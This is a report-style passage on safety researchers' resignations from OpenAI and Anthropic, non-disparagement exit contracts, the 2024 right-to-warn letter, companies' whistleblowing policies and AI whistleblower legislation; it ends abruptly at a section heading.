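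David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. In three and a half years at the company, he had led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed OpenAI's culture more than a lack of rules. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). The same principle could justify checks on a chief executive, but Robinson's complaint was about how carefully OpenAI worked between launches.

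OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed the company's safety tests. Robinson may have argued for this sort of caution while he worked there, but his essay probably did not cause it.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic in about late August and explained why on 26 November. He had joined in October 2024 and risen to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), he writes that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He thinks the company has sped up the AI race and made cooperation harder by distrusting competitors and China. But he gives it a great deal of credit for the evaluators, the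 training delay and the transfer of staff. The letter probably didn't cause the delay. Amodei announced the delay four days after the letter first appeared, but a training run due to begin in November was presumably already late.

| Researcher | Main stated reason | About leaders' power? | What the company did afterwards | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saunders, OpenAI, Feb 2024 | Lost faith in its decisions on AGI | Partly | No direct response | None |
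| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, Apr 2024 | Unready for AGI; leaders gaining power | Yes | Relaxed exit contracts | None (staff protection) |
| Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | None given | Unknown | Closed Superalignment | None |
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Too little priority for safety | No | Reassurances, then a board committee able to delay releases | Binding but narrow; cause unclear |
| Brundage, OpenAI, Oct 2024 | Publishing restrictions; independence | No | Closed AGI Readiness; offered him support | None |
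| Sharma, Anthropic, Feb 2026 | World in peril; values hard to live by | No | No known change | None |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, Feb 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Only over users' data | Went ahead with advertising | None |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic, Aug 2026 | Doubts that Anthropic does good | No | No known change | None |
| Coxon, Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Reckless race | No | Admitted embedded evaluators | Revocable policy; cause unclear |
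| Robinson, OpenAI, Oct 2026 | Too little care between launches | No | Described security and testing work | Statement |

Kokotajlo is the only one of the ten who plainly complained that particular leaders were gaining power, and even he didn't publicly name a rule that would have kept him at OpenAI. The others mostly wanted more safety work or a slower race, and when the companies made concessions, they tended to be on those subjects. Hardly anybody has resigned over a demand for something like an independent board, so these cases are a poor test of what researchers could get by doing so.

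### How a resignation could put pressure on leaders

A resignation most directly deprives a company of the researcher's skill, but OpenAI's closure of two safety teams suggests that it could do without those teams as they were organized. Coxon had more leverage in principle because he trained models, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months. By the end of November, Anthropic had chosen to move more than 100 people off the work that makes its models more capable, so it could evidently manage without him too.

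Bad publicity doesn't depend on how good the researcher is. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the software blogger paddo put the total a few days later at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received.

But a chief executive who agrees with the criticism is hard to embarrass. Paddo quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Publicity also has to reach someone who can hurt the company. Investors weren't put off, since Anthropic listed about ten weeks later at $1.5 trillion. Some sceptics see warnings of extinction as advertising for a powerful product. Coxon anticipated this and insisted that the fears were not a "marketing stunt".

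A resignation can also alert lawmakers, who can impose limits without the leaders' consent. This makes regulation the most promising route in principle, but its success depends on many things. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would stop companies from building certain models, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone overrule a chief executive about the models the company already had.

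In August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the AI safety bill SB 1047, that OpenAI's objections to the bill "do not seem in good faith". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September. The researchers' letter at least gave lawmakers an argument to use. A regulator learns from a resignation without evidence only that somebody is alarmed, and still has to find out what the executives did.

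A resignation can also warn potential recruits. Leike's criticism of OpenAI was well suited to this because he soon joined Anthropic, which showed recruits where he thought the work would go better. Coxon condemned both companies. His criticism might persuade someone to leave the field, but it gave anyone still determined to work on frontier models little reason to prefer one company to the other. Brundage thought people should still join OpenAI if they took seriously how their own conduct would shape its culture.

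### Whether the strongest objectors leave first

Resignations can weaken the next demand for limits on leaders' power, because the people who quit are often those who would have supported it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 would sign a letter asking for an independent board. If 50 of those 100 quit and the company doesn't replace them, the share who would sign falls from 10% to about 5%. If executives would take the letter seriously only with at least 100 signatures, it would now fail.

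Kokotajlo's figures fit this pattern. OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff within months, while it was hiring a finance chief, a product chief and other executives. He warned that those who remained would be prone to groupthink, because the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape what counts as reasonable inside a company. But he counted people by what they worked on, and some of the 16 who stayed may have objected as strongly as the 14 who left. To measure the effect properly, a company would have to survey its staff every year and compare the earlier answers of those who left with those of people who stayed. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison.

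Later events suggest that the resignations didn't silence dissent at OpenAI for long. Axios wrote in 2024 that they were at least as likely to be the end of dissent over the company's strategy of speed as a sign of a larger divide. Two years later, senior OpenAI researchers were among those who signed the July letter about slowing down. Newer employees can have doubts too, and when models break into other companies' systems, employees may start to object faster than objectors resign.

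Marks's remark that senior staff worry most also seems to count against the theory. If worried people leave first, those who stay long enough to become senior should be less worried than newcomers. But senior staff haven't necessarily been at the company longest, and they may see more of the alarming results.

People who fear AI don't necessarily disagree with their employer, and it is the disagreement that should drive them out. Someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and conclude that Anthropic must therefore stay ahead of less careful rivals. The examples of Hubinger and Marks show that Anthropic keeps some very worried people and that they feel able to speak, but neither asked for any limit on Amodei in the posts that Nolan quotes.

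Selection may also happen when companies hire. Zarkesh observes that few people leave Anthropic, so resignations alone can't have changed its staff's opinions much. He also believes the company selects for altruistic employees. If most of them arrive thinking the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, the company could have few internal opponents even if no one had resigned.

### The argument over leaving or staying

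The usual argument for a researcher to stay despite doubts about an employer is that if the company can easily fill the job, a resignation barely slows it down, and the replacement will probably care less about safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 90% chance of finding someone equally skilled but only a 30% chance of finding someone who would press its leaders as hard. By leaving, the researcher prevents on average 10% of whatever harm the work does and gives up 70% of their influence over the leaders. Leaving is then worthwhile only if the harm matters more than seven times as much as the influence, before counting anything the researcher could achieve outside the company.

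The best reply is that researchers who all reason this way give up the bargaining power they would have as a group. If 50 researchers each stay because they are replaceable, the company keeps 50 good researchers and never has to find out whether it could have replaced them all at once. Those who favour staying can answer that researchers have resigned one by one, and that each should decide based on what colleagues will actually do. That is right for someone deciding alone, but it is also a reason to talk to colleagues first, since a joint threat to resign unless the company met a specific demand would change what each of them has to weigh.

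The calculation also assumes that researchers can influence a company from inside, and the record at OpenAI is discouraging. Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Leike led a team but couldn't get enough computing power for it. Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good there but regrets not leaving sooner.

Supporters of staying can reply that an employee's influence may be small for years and then matter a great deal in a crisis. An employee can refuse to start a training run or tell a director what an executive has done with a model, and someone who has already quit can do neither. This seems to me their strongest argument, but it applies only to people who would have the relevant access and would actually refuse.

 

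Researchers who resign hope to be more credible outside the industry. Brundage argued that the public tends to dismiss the industry's own warnings as hype. Coxon could add that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from promoting the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

However, researchers who leave lose inside access, and their knowledge goes out of date within months. OpenAI offered Brundage early access to its models, which would have kept his knowledge current but made him depend on the company he meant to assess. Staying can also make a warning more credible. According to Nolan, Coxon's resignation stood out from earlier ones because Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon while still working for the company whose plans they were calling inadequate. Coxon's exit gave them an occasion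 to speak, so the most effective warning of 2026 required both a resignation and support from people who had stayed.

In his letter, Zarkesh challenges the judgement of anyone who decides to stay. He argues that Anthropic's staff see keeping the company ahead as an altruistic duty because they believe it is more likely than its rivals to do good. The more charitably they think of OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify Anthropic's own acceleration, so they have a motive to go on distrusting OpenAI. They also have a personal motive, since people who see themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Intelligent colleagues who share the bias make it harder to notice, and Zarkesh says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own until he had left.

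Coxon told Mills that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China. Kokotajlo said that AI companies in general are led by their incentives to conclude that it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

Zarkesh cites a current example: OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text. Companies normally guard these figures closely. He sees their publication as a gesture of good faith that could help companies agree on how to slow down together, but accepts that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its own position. He fears that Anthropic's staff will find reasonable objections to any such agreement and won't be able to tell which of them come from a wish to stay ahead.

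Defenders of staying can fairly reply that a motive for believing something doesn't make it false. OpenAI may be less careful than Anthropic, and the way to find out is to compare what the two companies do. Leaving also creates biases. Someone who has given up a career and a lot of money has a strong motive to conclude that the sacrifice was necessary. Zarkesh also spent the three months before his letter talking with employees of other labs, AI safety people and journalists, who have their own shared assumptions.

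Zarkesh could reply that the two biases have different consequences, because a company acts on its employees' mistakes but nobody has to act on his. He wants his former colleagues to question their beliefs about competitors while Anthropic is well placed to influence the industry, but his letter doesn't urge them to resign.

A researcher can partly guard against either bias by listing, before joining, the company decisions that would be a reason to leave, and giving the list to a friend who works elsewhere. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each step may have seemed reasonable to people who had accepted the previous one, but an early employee with such a list would have had to explain to the friend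 why the last step wasn't on it.

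## Exit contracts and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced. If Zarkesh had been leaving OpenAI in early 2024, he could have lost his vested equity for writing a letter like the one he wrote about Anthropic.

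Employers often pay for silence with money beyond what they already owe. OpenAI instead threatened to reclaim pay that people had already earned, which the employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called "egregious and unusual," according to Business Insider. Former staff who kept their equity could also have trouble selling it, because the company controlled who could take part in sales. Five US senators asked Altman to give up that power over critics too, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024).

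Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that when Sutskever and Leike left, "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". Because of the secrecy, a recruit comparing OpenAI with a rival couldn't tell former employees who had no complaints from those who had signed away the right to make them. The contracts therefore suppressed much of the warning that resignations can give recruits.

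### OpenAI's reversal in May 2024

The first people to resist refused to sign. When Kokotajlo resigned in April, the paperwork and OpenAI's messages made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo says he told the company that he couldn't sign because he thought the policy was unethical. OpenAI accepted his decision but kept the policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had fired, also refused to sign. He says the company offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed.

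Piper's first article appeared on a Friday. The next day, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", apologised for the contracts, and said he hadn't known about the threat but should have. The following Wednesday, Piper published leaked documents. One from April 2023 showed that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those papers gave the company near-arbitrary power over former employees' holdings. According to Gizmodo, other senior executives had signed restrictive documents too. Altman's signature made his ignorance harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read the clauses.

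On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers and released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The exceptions were those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

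Press coverage determined the timing. OpenAI had known since April that at least one employee considered the policy unethical, but it did not release former staff from it until six days after Vox's first article. Kokotajlo says the company changed course only under public pressure, and Sayidali and colleagues also credit the media.

Altman's account suggests that departing staff had more influence. In his apology, he wrote that OpenAI had been fixing its standard exit paperwork for about a month, which would mean the work began around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign. But the changes would have helped only people who left later. Altman invited worried former employees to contact him, but OpenAI didn't offer a general release until the leak had cast doubt on his story.

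Vox also depended on staff, and would have had little to print without the refusals to sign and the leaks. Kokotajlo was free to talk because he hadn't signed the exit agreement, and the second article relied on hundreds of leaked documents. If Vox hadn't published, OpenAI would probably have changed its exit paperwork quietly and left the old agreements in force. So departing researchers deserve a good share of the credit, though they earned it by giving up money and talking to a reporter, since their resignations alone had achieved nothing visible.

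OpenAI also had a commercial reason to back down, since a public threat to vested equity made its job offers less attractive. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the first article, and OpenAI told current staff about the change too. Its leaders gave up very little by making the concession. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he didn't want the power to do so.

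### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. After users of the online forum LessWrong raised the matter, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the clauses in July 2024 and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, lists this as a public renunciation of the clauses.

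No evidence has emerged that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested equity, so its terms seem to have been milder than OpenAI's. But a researcher who left OpenAI because it silenced people could have joined Anthropic and, on leaving, received another agreement that restricted criticism. This makes it harder to treat a move between companies as pressure for better governance.

Nobody is known to have resigned from Anthropic over the clauses. The company withdrew them about six weeks after OpenAI's reversal, when defending them would have embarrassed an employer that recruits partly on its reputation for caution. Competition for researchers may therefore have contributed indirectly, but OpenAI's scandal and the questions on LessWrong are enough to explain the change.

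### What the thirteen signatories asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By TIME's count, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The other six signatories, four current and two former OpenAI employees, were anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

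Nanda, who had also worked at Anthropic, said he had no particular warning to give about either employer. He wanted to make clear that the demands weren't aimed only at OpenAI. Only four current OpenAI employees signed the letter, whereas more than 700 had signed the threat to leave with Altman seven months earlier.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can supervise the companies properly, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the company itself, which might be failing to act on them.

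Ordinary whistleblower law didn't solve this, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. An engineer who told the authorities in 2024 that her employer was lying to investors would have had legal protection. She might have had none if she had reported that the company was about to release a dangerous model after a week of hurried testing, because no law set a minimum amount of testing.

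The signatories also wrote that they did not consider "bespoke structures of corporate governance" sufficient to overcome the financial incentives. OpenAI had just such a structure in November 2023, and its board couldn't make the dismissal of its chief executive stick. This may be why they didn't ask for a stronger board or any other direct limit on leaders. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

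1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
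4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not commit to the letter's principles. Google declined to comment.

The strongest objections were about confidential information. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some disclosures could be dangerous in themselves. He also feared it would damage the trust that had let staff at AI companies talk openly about extinction for years, on the understanding that they didn't leak. He would have supported a request for the right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. Mowshowitz, who was much more sympathetic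 to the letter, also thought that protecting disclosures of confidential information was "asking a lot". Companies might respond by not hiring safety researchers at all.

Achiam was right that the signatories left a lot to the judgment of employees, who would have to decide whether other processes had failed. But the signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once it existed, so a company worried about leaks could reduce the risk by creating one. His narrower version would also exclude some of the most useful warnings. Employees don't need to reveal anything confidential to say that AI is dangerous, but they usually do to report that a particular model failed a particular test.

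### How five companies measure up

No company seems to have adopted all of the letter's principles. The table gives a judgement for each principle, based on OpenAI's published policy, the Future of Life Institute's scores and the companies' known conduct. The institute scored each feature of a company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. It gave 0 where it had no information.

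| Company | No bans on criticism over risks | Anonymous route to board, regulators and outside experts | Culture of open criticism | Protection for public disclosure of confidential risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Mostly | Partly | Mixed record | Only under EU law |
| Anthropic | Mostly | Partly | Mostly, in practice | No |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly, by its own account | Partly | Little evidence | Yes, by its own account |
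| Meta | No | Partly | No | No |
| xAI | No evidence | Little evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The institute scored companies on agreements that forbid criticism, giving Anthropic and Google 9, OpenAI 7, and Meta and xAI 0. These scores measure whether a company states that its contracts can't block safety-related whistleblowing, but the signatories wanted more than that. A contract could let someone report a danger to a regulator and still forbid them to criticise the company in a newspaper. OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it had voided its non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees, which went further than its message in May.

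The institute found that Meta, by contrast, was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An earlier edition from the Future of Life Institute (2025) discusses the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, and notes that the US labour board had ruled some of Meta's clauses illegal. Wynn-Williams didn't work on AI, but her case could deter Meta researchers who are thinking of speaking out.

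The institute scored companies on whether investigators can hold a conversation with someone who reports anonymously. It gave Anthropic 10 and the other four companies in the table 0. The zero for OpenAI looks like a mistake, because OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, describes an Integrity Line through which the company can communicate with people while they stay anonymous. The policy also states that the company can't use metadata to identify them.

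How a company handles a report matters more for leaders' power. At OpenAI, the compliance team consults experts on a safety concern and decides whether to pass it to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's safety committee. The policy distinguishes this process from a formal investigation. An employee who reports anonymously therefore has no guaranteed way to reach the directors.

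Anthropic's own leaders receive its whistleblowing reports. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the executive in charge of the company's main safety policy, who was then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, and complaints about that executive go to Anthropic's president. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, calls the whistleblowing policy partial because it covers only breaches of the safety policy. The feature closest to a check on leaders is a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 for this, while its two main rivals, OpenAI and Google, received 10.

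Meta told the institute that it was developing a channel for AI risks that would send reports to an internal governance body, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protect people who take concerns to government agencies. None of the five companies is known to have built the anonymous channel to independent experts that the signatories requested, though Anthropic's embedded evaluators could eventually serve that purpose if staff may speak to them freely.

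Whether a company tolerates open criticism is harder to judge from documents. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs after publicly supporting Coxon, which is good evidence that Anthropic does. OpenAI's researchers also criticise it in public, but in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and the remaining staff will notice that. OpenAI's dismissal of three more employees in October again raised the question of whether it was retaliating.

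OpenAI still treats publicly sharing confidential information as a serious offence. Its policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, and only the appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act or when danger is imminent. The institute gave Google 10 for this kind of protection, partly based on answers about a policy that Google hasn't published. Anthropic, Meta and xAI received 0. Two years after the letter, no company has publicly promised all its staff worldwide that they can take confidential evidence of a danger to the press as a last resort.

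Overall scores have risen since the Future of Life Institute's November figures (2025). Anthropic went from 4.7 to 5.7, Google from 4.9 to 5.6, OpenAI from 4.8 to 5.4 and Meta from 2.2 to 4.7, while xAI stayed at 1.0. Some of this reflects more disclosure rather than better protection. Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 but not in 2025, so part of its increase may come from disclosing rules it already had.

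The letter's influence on these policies is doubtful. OpenAI says it introduced the Integrity Line in March 2024, before Kokotajlo resigned. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the company published its policy that October, after the row over its exit contracts. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, and AIWI credits it as the first company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. But a California law requiring an anonymous channel was due to take effect two weeks later. AIWI may be right about the publication, since the law didn't require Anthropic to publish its policy. The law did, however, give the company a strong reason to have a policy in order.

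AIWI had also been campaigning for publication since July. One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reports.

### From the letter to the law

The signatories had complained that the law didn't protect them, but Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules do forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, which regulates US financial markets. In July 2024, some OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's contracts. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), the non-disparagement terms allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC, and staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers also alleged that employees had to keep the contracts' terms secret and give up the financial rewards that Congress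 offers to whistleblowers.

Only the SEC could enforce those rules, and it seems not to have imposed a penalty. Even a successful case would have protected only reports about securities violations, not warnings about a dangerous model.

Senators used letters to press OpenAI about its contracts, though the letters couldn't force it to change them. On 22 July, the five senators asked it to confirm that it wouldn't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. It replied on 31 July that it had voided them. The next day Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade, cited the right-to-warn letter and asked for copies of the revised contracts and for the number of times employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. A week later, Warren asked in a letter which document would govern if OpenAI's handbook protected whistleblowers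 but an employee's contract didn't, which mattered because a handbook is easy to rewrite.

California passed the first of these protections written for AI companies in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Covered employees may tell the authorities that a developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal costs. The state's attorney general enforces the law's other duties.

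*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law reduced the number of people it protects. The final version covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not, even though the people who train models have the most bargaining power. The danger they report must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

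Grassley's Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any role. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would protect them even if they were wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. They could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to act.

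Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department didn't reach a final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. Remedies would include getting their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation. No employment contract could take these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's couldn't have prevented Kokotajlo from warning Congress. But the bill doesn't mention the press or the public, and neither does the corresponding part of SB 53.

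The bill isn't yet law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed it still in its first Senate committee in June 2026, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support it. Also in June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

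Congress might also weaken what California has done. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would override them too. Whether SB 53's whistleblower terms survived would depend on the wording. The Senate draft would at least let the federal government block an unsafe model, which would give whistleblowers an authority that could act on their reports.

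Researchers deserve part of the credit for these laws. Kokotajlo's refusal and the right-to-warn letter gave legislators a clear example, and Grassley cited the letter nine months before he introduced his bill. But he had wanted to restrict such contracts long before OpenAI existed. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

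### Whether protected speech limits leaders

A whistleblower law limits executives' power over employees, because a court can stop them from punishing an employee for a protected report. But the law doesn't restrain the conduct that the employee reported. For that, the report has to reach someone who can overrule the executives.

Aschenbrenner says he tried this. He wrote a memo about OpenAI's weak security and, after a major incident, shared it with the board. By his account, the company gave him an official warning for doing so and later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. If his account is right, better protection would have let him keep his job, but the directors would still have had to decide whether to act on security.

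Protected speech also works poorly when leaders haven't broken a rule. In the invented Halden case, suppose using an unreleased model to plan a campaign against a director was legal and endangered nobody's life. SB 53 wouldn't protect an employee who reported it, and the federal bill probably wouldn't either. If Halden's charter required independent directors to approve such uses, the employee would at least have a breach to report and someone to report it to. Limits on leaders and protected speech therefore make each other more useful.

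The best argument that protected speech limits leaders' power is that leaders may behave better if they expect someone to talk. Suppose 20 employees know about an abuse and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%, and a cautious executive might drop the plan. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because one dismissal can frighten all 20 employees.

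The effect also shrinks as AI agents take over the work. If only three people know about misconduct, doubling each person's chance of reporting it raises the chance that at least one does from 14% to 27%. If an executive needs nobody's help, there is no one to report them, and catching them would require an independently held log of how the models were used.

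## Whether competition for recruits rewards stronger governance

An AI company might put its usage logs under independent control, or give its board real power over the chief executive, to help it hire. If safety-minded researchers prefer employers whose leaders are accountable, a company that limits its leaders' power will attract and keep more of these researchers, and rivals will have to copy the limits or lose staff. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar argument about safety in general, telling Nolan that the company has tried to create a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

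Competition for recruits can lead companies to limit their leaders' power only if three things are true. Researchers must care about these limits when they choose a job. The company with stronger limits must gain staff as a result. Its rivals must then respond by limiting their own leaders, although they could offer more money or safety research instead.

### Why researchers moved to Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, left in December 2020, and 14 colleagues, including his sister Daniela, eventually followed him, according to a Contrary Research company profile (Guo, Ao, Segal and colleagues, 2026). Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology.

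A more detailed account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished, describes years of quarrels over who was in charge. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't run the company. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board. He also refused to work with Brockman.

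Reporting to the board would have put Amodei's research beyond Altman's control, limiting Altman's power but increasing Amodei's. Amodei had also fallen out with OpenAI's leaders over credit, and was angry that they hadn't told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. His demand may have come from an objection to unchecked power, a desire for more power himself, or both.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. A founder could agree completely with this view of what a company should do and still run the company alone.

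The exit isn't known to have led to any new limit on Altman. It did create a competitor, Anthropic, which its founders set up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. But Anthropic didn't publicly describe its Long-Term Benefit Trust until 2023, so researchers who joined in its first two years were mostly trusting the founders. In Amodei's explanation, quoted by Guo and colleagues, the group believed in both making models larger and working on alignment, and "we really trusted each other".

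Researchers who trust a company's leader may not look for limits on that leader's power. A researcher who distrusts a chief executive can look for a company where the chief executive's character matters less, or for a chief executive they like better. The 2024 departures from OpenAI look more like the latter. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, one insider describes trust in Altman "collapsing bit by bit", a complaint more about him than about the rules he worked under.

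When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he wrote that he wanted to continue the superalignment mission and listed the research topics his new team would cover. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August. He said that he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. About six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Murati reportedly had a board vote that outweighed all the other directors' votes combined, which suggests that Schulman was not choosing employers by the limits on their leaders' power.

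No public survey seems to have asked AI researchers how much they would give up for stronger governance. A good one would ask them to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs that differed in pay, research topic and who could dismiss the chief executive. Their choices would show how much pay they would trade for stronger governance, apart from any effect of an employer's reputation. Without such a survey, most of the evidence is what researchers write when they change jobs, and they have reasons to be tactful to both employers.

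### Who gains and keeps staff

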